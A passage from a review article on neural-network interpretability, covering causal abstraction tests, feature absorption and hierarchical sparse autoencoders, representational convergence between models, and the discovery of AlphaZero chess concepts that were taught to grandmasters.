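A perfect score is also possible if the copied part holds a and b separately rather than their sum. The swap then brings over 4 and 5, the network adds 3, and the output is again 12. To find out whether the network has formed the sum at that point, one would also check that the part looks the same for inputs with the same sum, such as 4 + 5 and 2 + 7, as it should if it stores only the sum.

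In a network, the variable may be spread over many units. The usual method, distributed alignment search, therefore learns a map φ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. It swaps some of these coordinates and converts back with φ⁻¹. Training adjusts φ until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. In most work, φ is a rotation or something equally simple, which amounts to assuming that concepts are directions.

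### When the mapping does the work

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test is empty, because any network that solves a task can be mapped to any algorithm that solves it. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
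- No layer loses information, so different inputs always have different activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows why the theorem is plausible. Suppose the network really computes a + (b + c). Its activation still identifies the input, so a sufficiently powerful φ can compute a + b and put it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ only has to produce an activation that makes the network output 12. The swap therefore succeeds even though φ, not the network, computed a + b.

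Sutter and colleagues trained such maps. In one task, the network decides whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that first computes both equalities dropped sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared, so the drop alone does not show that the network no longer held the two equalities separately. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy.

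A second task used Pythia, a family of small open language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the maps still aligned them with the algorithm, and scored 100% on untrained models of every size. An untrained model cannot use the order of the names to find the recipient, so a perfect score from a flexible map gives no evidence of how a trained model does the task.

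The maps sometimes failed in practice. For an algorithm that first copies x₁ and then compares, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this case.

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at about step 3,000, linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own did. The restricted test can therefore distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that has not. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found concepts that are not stored that way. A failed linear test, such as the weak steering of Qwen3 14B, could mean either that the model does not use the level or that it stores the level nonlinearly.

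Other restrictions come from a similar, earlier debate about probes. One can train the same kind of map on arbitrary labels to see how much it could memorise, report how accuracy rises with the map's complexity, or penalise the map for the number of bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues note that none of these settled that debate. They also point out that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

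It is therefore sensible to require that a map generalise, but testing it on inputs held out from training is not enough, because random networks passed that test in the experiments. The new inputs would have to differ in kind from the training inputs, for instance in the type of sentence. Running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network is easier and should be routine.

### An intermediate fact and a planned rhyme

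Another way to keep the mapping from performing the computation itself is to find the network's parts before choosing the algorithm. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate some of the model's internal computations using a small number of active features. They then drew attribution graphs, each for a single prompt, in which the nodes are features and the links show how much one feature directly contributes to another. Because the graphs describe the imitation, the researchers checked their main conclusions by changing features in the original model.

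In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could reach the answer, Austin, through a memorised link between the two cities or through the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital, and Dallas also contributed to Austin directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, taken from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

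This is an interchange intervention on a level of a hierarchy, since a state contains its cities. It also avoids two of the problems above. The edit changed "Texas", but the test looked at the capital, so the result cannot come from just making the word "California" more likely. And nobody had trained the features to make the swap succeed, whereas that kind of training allowed Sutter and colleagues' maps to align with random networks.

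In the other case, the model planned ahead. It had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led to a line ending in "habit", and inserting features for "green" led to one ending in "green". The earlier words in the line changed to suit the new ending. The model had therefore represented a goal several words ahead and used it to choose the words leading up to it, which is a small hierarchy in time.

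Both cases rely on the researchers' judgement, because they grouped features by hand and decided what each group meant. The imitation also leaves out part of what the network does, including how it computes where to attend. The researchers report that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two cases show that a large model can use an intermediate level, but not how often it does so.

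### Evidence that a model uses a level

Take the claim that a model uses "country" as a level between city and region. Four kinds of evidence together would make it convincing:

- The method finds the country for cities in parts of the world on which nobody fitted it, and it does much worse with shuffled labels and on an untrained copy of the model.
- Changing the country changes other answers correctly. If Egypt replaces China in the representation of Leping, the model should place the city in Northern Africa and give its currency as the Egyptian pound, although nobody fitted the edit to either question. Facts that do not depend on the country, such as the number of letters in the city's name, should stay the same.
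- The source of the value makes no difference. "China" taken from a prompt about Beijing should have the same effect as "China" taken from a prompt about Shanghai. Otherwise the edit may be carrying over the details of a city and not a summary of them.
- Removing the country damages the answers that need it. The size of the damage shows how much the model relies on this route and how much on shortcuts, such as the direct link from Dallas to Austin.

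Sakata and colleagues provide the most evidence that models store concepts at several levels, with results on unseen branches in five domains, but they tested steering only on the parent's name. The Dallas experiment gives much stronger evidence that models use those levels, but it covers one kind of question in one model.

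## Do sparse autoencoders find a hierarchy or impose one?

In the Dallas experiment, the researchers had to group features by hand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose features already formed a tree would save much of that work, but the sparsity penalty discourages such a tree. For the word "robin", the penalty is lower when one feature stands for both "robin" and "bird" than when each has its own feature.

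### Why a sparsity penalty disturbs hierarchy

Suppose a parent concept, "starts with S", is present in 1,000 inputs, and a child concept, the word "short", is present in 200 of them. If each feature is active wherever its concept is present, the SAE uses 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 feature activations. It needs only 1,000 if the child's feature represents the sum of the two directions and the parent's feature is inactive on the 200 inputs that contain the child. Both solutions give the same reconstruction, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it.

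The penalty falls by less when it adds up the sizes of the activations instead of counting them. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the merged feature needs an activation of √2, and the total is 800 + 200√2, or about 1,083, which is still less than 1,200.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption and showed that hierarchy causes it. They trained a small SAE on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE's feature for the child merged both directions, and its feature for the parent did not fire when the child was present. The other two features stayed intact. Absorption is therefore a distorted sign of hierarchy in the data, and they suggest that researchers might use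 it to detect parent–child relations.

They found the same thing in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" pointed only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature, but it was about five times as active. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. Someone who looked only at the main feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the first letter of "short".

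Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several features together stand in for the parent feature, or where the parent feature is weakly active.

### How dictionary size changes the apparent levels

If five children with 200 inputs each cover all 1,000 of the parent's inputs, the SAE can drop the parent's feature and use 1,000 activations instead of 2,000. This is called feature splitting. The parent's direction is still a component of each child's direction, but no feature represents it alone. Splitting requires room for five features where one might have been enough, so it becomes more common as the dictionary grows.

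In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 features on a small language model trained on children's stories. The SAE with 300 features had one that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not respond to "Lily", which had its own feature. The paper also cites a finding by Leask and co-authors that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only a third of its features are new concepts. The others are similar to features of the smaller SAE but represent the activations more sparsely.

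Lining up small and large dictionaries therefore produces something that looks like a tree, but the researcher's choice of sizes determines how many levels it has. Some of its branches may also be false. If red triangles are common, a single "red triangle" feature can represent one with one activation instead of two for "red" and "triangle". A large dictionary may then appear to divide "red" into red triangles, red squares and red circles, even though colour and shape are independent.

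The strength of the penalty matters too. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider activations in which several children are present at once. Suppose that three fruits are present, and that each is the sum of a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 and a perpendicular direction of its own with length 0.5. Three separate features cost 3λ, where λ is the penalty per active feature. A single "fruit" feature costs λ plus a squared error of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so it is the cheaper option when λ is above 0.375. For k children whose own directions have length α, the threshold is

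λ = α²k / (k − 1).

The paper calls this absorption as well, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones. When only one child is present, the specific feature gives a lower loss at any λ, because it incurs the same sparsity penalty as the general feature and leaves no reconstruction error. A sparsity penalty can therefore remove the general feature if the children usually occur alone, or the specific features if they usually occur together.

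### Designs that try to keep the levels

Bussmann and colleagues proposed to train several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. The first m₁ features must rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on, and the loss adds up the errors:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. Suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" only in a larger one. On each of the 200 inputs with "short", the smallest dictionary misses the child's direction, for a squared error of 1. If the parent's feature is silent as well, the error is 2, so absorption adds 200 to the loss. In tests on artificial trees, these Matryoshka SAEs kept parents active where ordinary SAEs did not. They also reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B, with slightly worse reconstruction. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse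 Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features in different training runs or at different levels of sparsity.

Another version uses one dictionary and nests the sparsity levels instead. It reconstructs each activation several times, for example from the 64 most active features, then the top 128, and so on. The larger budgets presumably leave more room for a parent and child to be active together.

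Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Their H-SAE has a top-level dictionary of general concepts, and each of these has its own small dictionary of children. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ_j (z_j d_j + c_j),

where j runs over the active general features, z_j d_j is the contribution of the general concept and c_j that of one child. "Corgi" becomes "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs, as in the geometry that Park and colleagues described. A child dictionary runs only when its parent is active, so a child can never be active without its parent. A further term in the loss rewards the top level for rebuilding the activation without the children, which should keep the general features meaningful.

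Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B. They report that the H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE and that their features were at least as interpretable. In their main example, a "marriage" feature has children for divorce, engagement and marriage, which are related topics, though a divorce is not a kind of marriage.

With matching pursuit, the SAE selects its features one at a time. It picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. After it subtracts "bird", the remainder is perpendicular to "bird", so the next feature has to add something new. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), this method captured hierarchical structure in artificial data that ordinary SAEs missed.

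### When a parent covers an unrelated child

These designs leave open how to decide that one feature is the parent of another. The usual criterion is coverage, which requires the parent to be active on nearly all inputs where the child is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that unrelated features can meet this criterion. One feature in their SAE had no clear meaning but covered many specific features simply because it was active on about 20% of all tokens. Another responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for political parties counted as its child.

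Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect where the child is active and treat its weights as the true direction of the child's concept, d*. If d_p and d_c are the directions of the parent and child features, the score for the pair is

min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p).

The score is high only if both features help build the child's concept. The time feature failed this test for political parties and passed it for two narrower kinds of time expression.

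Tree SAE is trained to satisfy both conditions. Each feature below the top level has an assigned parent and can be active only when that parent is. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after the first level, after the first two levels, and so on, which encourages parent and child to build the concept together. From time to time, the program takes children that have stopped responding to anything and reassigns them to parents with a large accumulated error.

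On GPT-2 small, a much higher proportion of parent–child pairs met both conditions in Tree SAE than in ordinary, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs. This is partly to be expected, since the other SAEs were not designed to meet them. On measures of absorption and splitting from earlier work, Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, and matching pursuit did worse than an ordinary SAE. Many of Tree SAE's features were never active, and some of its pairs still failed the reconstruction condition.

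### A common test for six designs

Each design came with its own evidence until Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six of them by the same measures. They derived seven requirements from what a hierarchy of general and specific concepts should look like. In their example, "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket".

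| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a coherent meaning | Average similarity of the images on which it is active |
| Children are more specific than parents | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings belong together | Similarity between the siblings' most typical images |
| A child implies its parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
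| The parent is at least as strongly active | How often this holds when both are active |
| Parents usually appear in a specific form | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Parent and child rise together | Correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child |

The SAEs were trained on activations from three models: CLIP, which learned from images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Each SAE had about 6,144 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

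Only H-SAE comes with a tree, so Grandien and colleagues built one for each of the others. They linked a parent feature to a child if the parent was active on at least 90% of the child's inputs, giving more weight to inputs on which the child was strongly active. They removed small fragments, features with more than about 300 children, and links that merely skipped a level. Averages over three training runs on CLIP follow, with the most general features at level one.

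| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Maximum depth | Features below level two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 2,120 | 3.67 | 80 |
| Separate groups of coarse and fine features | 974 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.67 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | none | 0 |

All the designs except nested sparsity produced hierarchies with essentially two levels. Even the ordinary SAE, which reached a maximum depth of 3.67, had only 4% of its linked features below the second level. Nested sparsity also gave the deepest hierarchies on DINOv2 (6.33) and Gemma 4 (4.67). Because the designs compared similarly on all three models, Grandien and colleagues attribute the difficulties mainly to how the SAEs are trained.

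The ordinary SAE gives the best evidence that hierarchies are not simply a product of the design. Its training doesn't reward levels, yet about a third of its features formed a hierarchy in which children were usually more specific than their parents and siblings were similar. However, parents were seldom active at the same time as any of their children, and when they were, the activation strengths of parent and child were largely inconsistent.

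H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its parents and children were reliably active together, as the design ensures, but the children were almost never more specific than the parents. For example, one parent feature responded to kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either. The imposed hierarchy therefore lacked semantic meaning, at least on images. Muchane and colleagues tested H-SAE on text, so the two results do not directly conflict.

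The depth of the nested-sparsity hierarchy also calls for some caution, because some of the lower levels may consist of near-duplicates. Features at level two were clearly more specific than those at level one, but specificity changed little further down. Siblings also became harder to tell apart. Among inputs that activated at least one of two closest siblings, 6.5% activated both at level one and 48.5% did at level two. About 1,700 features overlapped with a sibling on more than half of such inputs.

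Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. For example, a tennis feature might be only weakly active when the tennis racket feature is strongly active. Every design with a hierarchy had a substantial number of families with this pattern, although the average correlation between parent and child was positive. Nested designs reduced the hard form of absorption but did not eliminate the soft one. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

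One of their examples suggests that the SAEs picked up something about the model. The nested-sparsity SAE for CLIP grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under one feature, "pool". The pictures have little in common, but CLIP learned from captions, which use the same word for all three. A person classifying scenes sensibly would be unlikely to group them this way.

The comparison has three main limits:

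- It covers only image data, so the rankings may differ for text.
- All the graphs except H-SAE's depend on co-activation, which is also one of the things being measured. Matching pursuit tends to keep similar features from being active together, so an empty graph may partly reflect the method of drawing links. A different method did give it a graph, but in only 3% of the pairs was the child more specific than its parent.
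- No human ratings entered the measures. Similarity between images stands in for meaning, although the measure of specificity did give the expected order for 94% of the links in ImageNet's existing hierarchy of classes.

The 90% rule is also a version of the coverage criterion that Cao and colleagues criticise. Removing features with hundreds of children filters out those that are active too often, but not cases like the time feature that was weakly active on political parties.

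### Different dictionaries and curved concepts

According to *HiPACE*, Leask and co-authors found that independently trained SAEs divide the same activations inconsistently. An SAE's dictionary is therefore not canonical, and its hierarchy may not be either. Grandien and colleagues found that the size and shape of their hierarchies hardly changed between training runs, but two hierarchies with 2,120 features each can still contain different parents and children.

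*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on continuous shapes rather than trees. Many concepts vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curve or surface (a manifold). In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. Moving an activation step by step from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

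An SAE can represent such a curve in two ways. A small group of features can span the space that contains the whole curve, with the same features active at every point. Or each feature can cover a short stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. The SAEs used many more features than the curve's dimension required, some redundant and some specific to one region. There are many equally good ways to divide a curve into stretches, so different training runs can produce different features without any of them being wrong.

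This complicates the search for hierarchies. On the curve for years, some features responded to a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Someone could classify 1987 as part of the 1980s or as a year ending in 7, but both labels describe positions on the same curve. A small dictionary might divide temperatures into cold and hot, and a larger one into ranges of five degrees. The narrow ranges would fit inside the broad ones and pass a coverage test, even though the SAE created the boundaries.

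Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of features instead, using a statistical model that separates direct links between features from links that arise only because both features are common. Features that cover different parts of a curve often exclude each other, so strong negative links are as informative as positive ones. The method found known groups for temperature and colour, and a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. The researchers call the method a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things. A tree may also be the wrong shape for other reasons. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes graphs that combine different kinds of relation between features.

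### What would show that the tree belongs to the model

A tree of features might come from the model's training, regularities in its inputs, the SAE, or the rule used to link features. Distinguishing these sources takes several comparisons.

Researchers can again separate what the model learned from regularities in the inputs by training an SAE on an untrained copy of the model. Only the parts of the tree that this SAE does not reproduce are evidence of learning. Grandien and colleagues used a weaker control, comparing their scores with those for random selections of images and features.

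Random families can test the rule for drawing links. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much more closely an SAE's directions matched a parent concept from WordNet than its children. On families they had not used to develop the measure, it followed the order their theory predicted, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers of Pythia-160m. When they replaced the real children with children from other families, none of 500 random versions gave as strong a result. But they had dropped the measure they originally registered because it mostly reflected the number of children, and they chose a different replacement for each layer. Their random families also did not match the real ones in word frequency or spelling similarity.

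To test how much the SAE shapes the hierarchy, researchers can train several SAEs with different starting weights, dictionary sizes and penalties, and count how many parent–child pairs reappear. They should also run the procedure on artificial data that has no hierarchy, such as independent features or a continuous curve. If it finds a tree in that data, finding one in a language model is weak evidence that the model has a hierarchy.

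It remains unclear whether the model uses the two levels differently. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a parent's direction to the activations made words for the parent category more likely, and reversing it made them less likely. But adding a child's direction shifted the output by the same median amount. The experiment therefore shows that the family as a whole affects the output, but it doesn't separate the parent's effect from the child's.

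A more precise test would change one level at a time, as in the earlier test for "country". Replacing "robin" with "penguin" should change the model's answer about flying but not about feathers, while replacing "bird" with "fish" should change the answer about feathers for both robins and penguins. Researchers would need to edit the "bird" direction everywhere it appears in the SAE, including within the features for particular species. Otherwise, absorption could make it look as if the model doesn't use the general concept.

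## Do machines and people form the same abstractions?

A tool could find exactly the levels of abstraction a network uses and still not make the network readable, if those levels were unfamiliar to people. When people and the network share an abstraction, a name may be enough, since anyone who knows what a bird is can understand the label "bird". But if an abstraction is unfamiliar, someone has to teach it through examples or build it from concepts people already have.

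The translation theorem guarantees matching abstractions only for learners who predict the same observations equally well. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks form the same abstractions as each other, or as people.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

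They compared networks using nearest neighbours. For each picture in a set, they listed the k pictures with the most similar activations in a vision model, and for its caption, the k captions with the most similar activations in a language model. The score is the average share of pictures in the first list whose captions are in the second. It can compare models with different numbers of dimensions, without matching one model's directions to the other's.

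Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly than those that did badly. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for each caption matched a vision model's for the corresponding picture. But the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours matched on average. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 pairs, so the agreement was well above chance but far from complete.

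Huh and colleagues suggested three causes:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger models can come closer to the best representation, if there is one.
- Networks are biased towards simple fits, and the bias grows with size.

They also derived convergence for an idealised learner that has to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. Its best representation makes their dot product equal, up to a constant, to

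log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b. If each event makes up 10% of what happens and the pair makes up 4% of nearby pairs, the value is log 4. A camera and a diary that each gave every event its own unique record would have the same statistics, so the two learners would end up with the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, as we would expect if missing information limits that agreement.

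### Agreement about neighbours but not distances

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that a model's size can inflate its similarity scores in two ways. First, measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once. With a limited number of items, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this score grows with the width of the layers. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

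To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search over layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and 1 is the maximum, a raw score s becomes

max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

For example, a wide model with a raw score of 0.50 and a τ of 0.45 gets 0.09. A narrow model with a raw score of 0.30 and a τ of 0.20 gets 0.13, so the apparently less similar model scores higher.

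Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to distances between nearby items showed no agreement after the correction. The representations of more capable models are therefore more alike in which items are close together, but not in how close those items are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

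Two models can both place robins near sparrows and oaks near beeches, but one may place birds closer to fish and the other closer to trees. Finding the same neighbours in both models is therefore better evidence that they share narrow categories than that they share broad ones.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for agreement about overall structure by comparing skeletons, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The agreement between skeletons is therefore mostly the same local agreement about nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but there is no established trend with model size.

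An item's nearest neighbours also depend on the sample size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to a million and found that the trend with language ability became much weaker. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of the small set but the closest 0.001% of the large one. In the small set, a robin's nearest neighbour might be any bird, while in the large one it is more likely to be another robin in a similar pose. The models may therefore agree best at an intermediate scale, finer than the overall layout but coarser than the details of single pictures.

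Other results suggest that captions and training objectives matter as well as size. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, although vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a 109-million-parameter text model trained with a different objective aligned more closely with vision models than language models 660 times larger did.

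### Where vision models depart from people

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) compares vision models with people. A person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, which guessing gets right a third of the time. For a model, the researchers find the two pictures whose activations have the largest dot product and count the third as the odd one out.

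Their dataset, Levels, contains judgements from 473 people, according to their 2024 preprint of the same title. Some sets of three pictures have each picture from a broadly different category, and some have all three from one category. Others have two pictures from one category and one from another, which tests the boundary between them. The answer that most people chose counts as correct.

| Type of comparison | Models before realignment | Models after realignment | Agreement among people |
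|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score higher than the agreement among people because it only has to match the majority, while individuals often differ from it.

An image classifier had the lowest score on broad categories, 36%, but classifiers did very well at category boundaries, which their training labels mark. Training on language didn't close the gap either. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which process both text and images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

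This doesn't contradict *MAME*, which reports that people and image networks agree on high-level image features but differ in low-level processing. *MAME* uses "high-level" to mean a later stage of processing, and a feature at a later stage can still represent a narrow category.

Muttenthaler and colleagues realigned the models in three steps:

1. They fitted a linear map to the activations of one strong image model so that its similarities predicted people's choices and how uncertain those choices were. The data were 4.7 million judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. A penalty kept the map close to a simple rescaling, to preserve fine distinctions.
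2. They used this "teacher" to sort ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They then drew ten million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's similarities.
3. They trained other models to reproduce those similarities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

After this training, pictures from the same category tended to move closer together and those from different broad categories moved apart. One classifier had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but now placed them near other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more human, as its correlation with people's response times on broad comparisons rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

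The realigned models were also better at ordinary tasks. They improved in 32 of 40 comparisons that involved learning categories from one example each. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains suggest that people's broad categories contain useful information. But people chose the categories in these tests, which may favour a model that groups things as people do.

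### Chess concepts that people had not learned

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players did not already have.

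AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse ones and looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the better and the worse line. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met the conditions, they chose the sparsest, measured by the sum of its absolute values. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

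They then filtered the candidates in two ways. One filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

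The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, first on its own games and then on human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but some people may already have understood it.

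Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
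| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, without a name or an explanation for each concept. One went from solving none of four puzzles on a concept to solving two. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, which later allows a queen sacrifice. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are familiar ideas, but the combination was unexpected. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture such a concept, and that a truly new one may need a new word.

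The study is too small to show how well this kind of teaching works in general. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and 13 whole numbers with this split and average have a standard error of at least about 0.3.

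The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The participants may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players. But the scores may also miss some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, their 2023 preprint, notes that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final phase but chose another. Schut and colleagues call the published study a proof of concept, which seems right.

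### Whether agreement comes from the world

If the world favours some abstractions, learners with different designs should tend to find the same ones. But they could also agree for other reasons. People photograph what they think is worth photographing and write captions about what they notice, so vision and language models may agree because human perception shaped both sets of data.

Realigning models with human judgements can also make them converge. Models with different training objectives had dissimilar representations before Muttenthaler and colleagues realigned them, and much more similar ones afterwards. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also influence convergence, because they often set out to build systems that reason as people do.

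AlphaZero is the best evidence that human data and labels are not the only cause of the overlap between machine and human concepts, since it had neither. But it played with the same rules and goal as people, so the shared task may explain the overlap. Probes cannot show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves.

If the new chess concepts are real, they count against the strong claim that all capable learners end up with the same abstractions. They fit Ruthenis's weaker position that a learner's abstractions depend partly on its data. They also suggest that a learner's ability affects which abstractions it forms, because AlphaZero plays better than any person.

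To distinguish between the explanations for images, researchers could train the same network on two equally large collections, one of people's photographs and one of frames from automatic cameras in randomly chosen places. They would train three versions on each collection: one without labels, one with ordinary broad labels such as "animal" and "plant", and one with scrambled labels that put some animals, plants and tools in each class. They could then use the broad comparisons in Levels to measure how far each version agrees with people, with an untrained network as a baseline.

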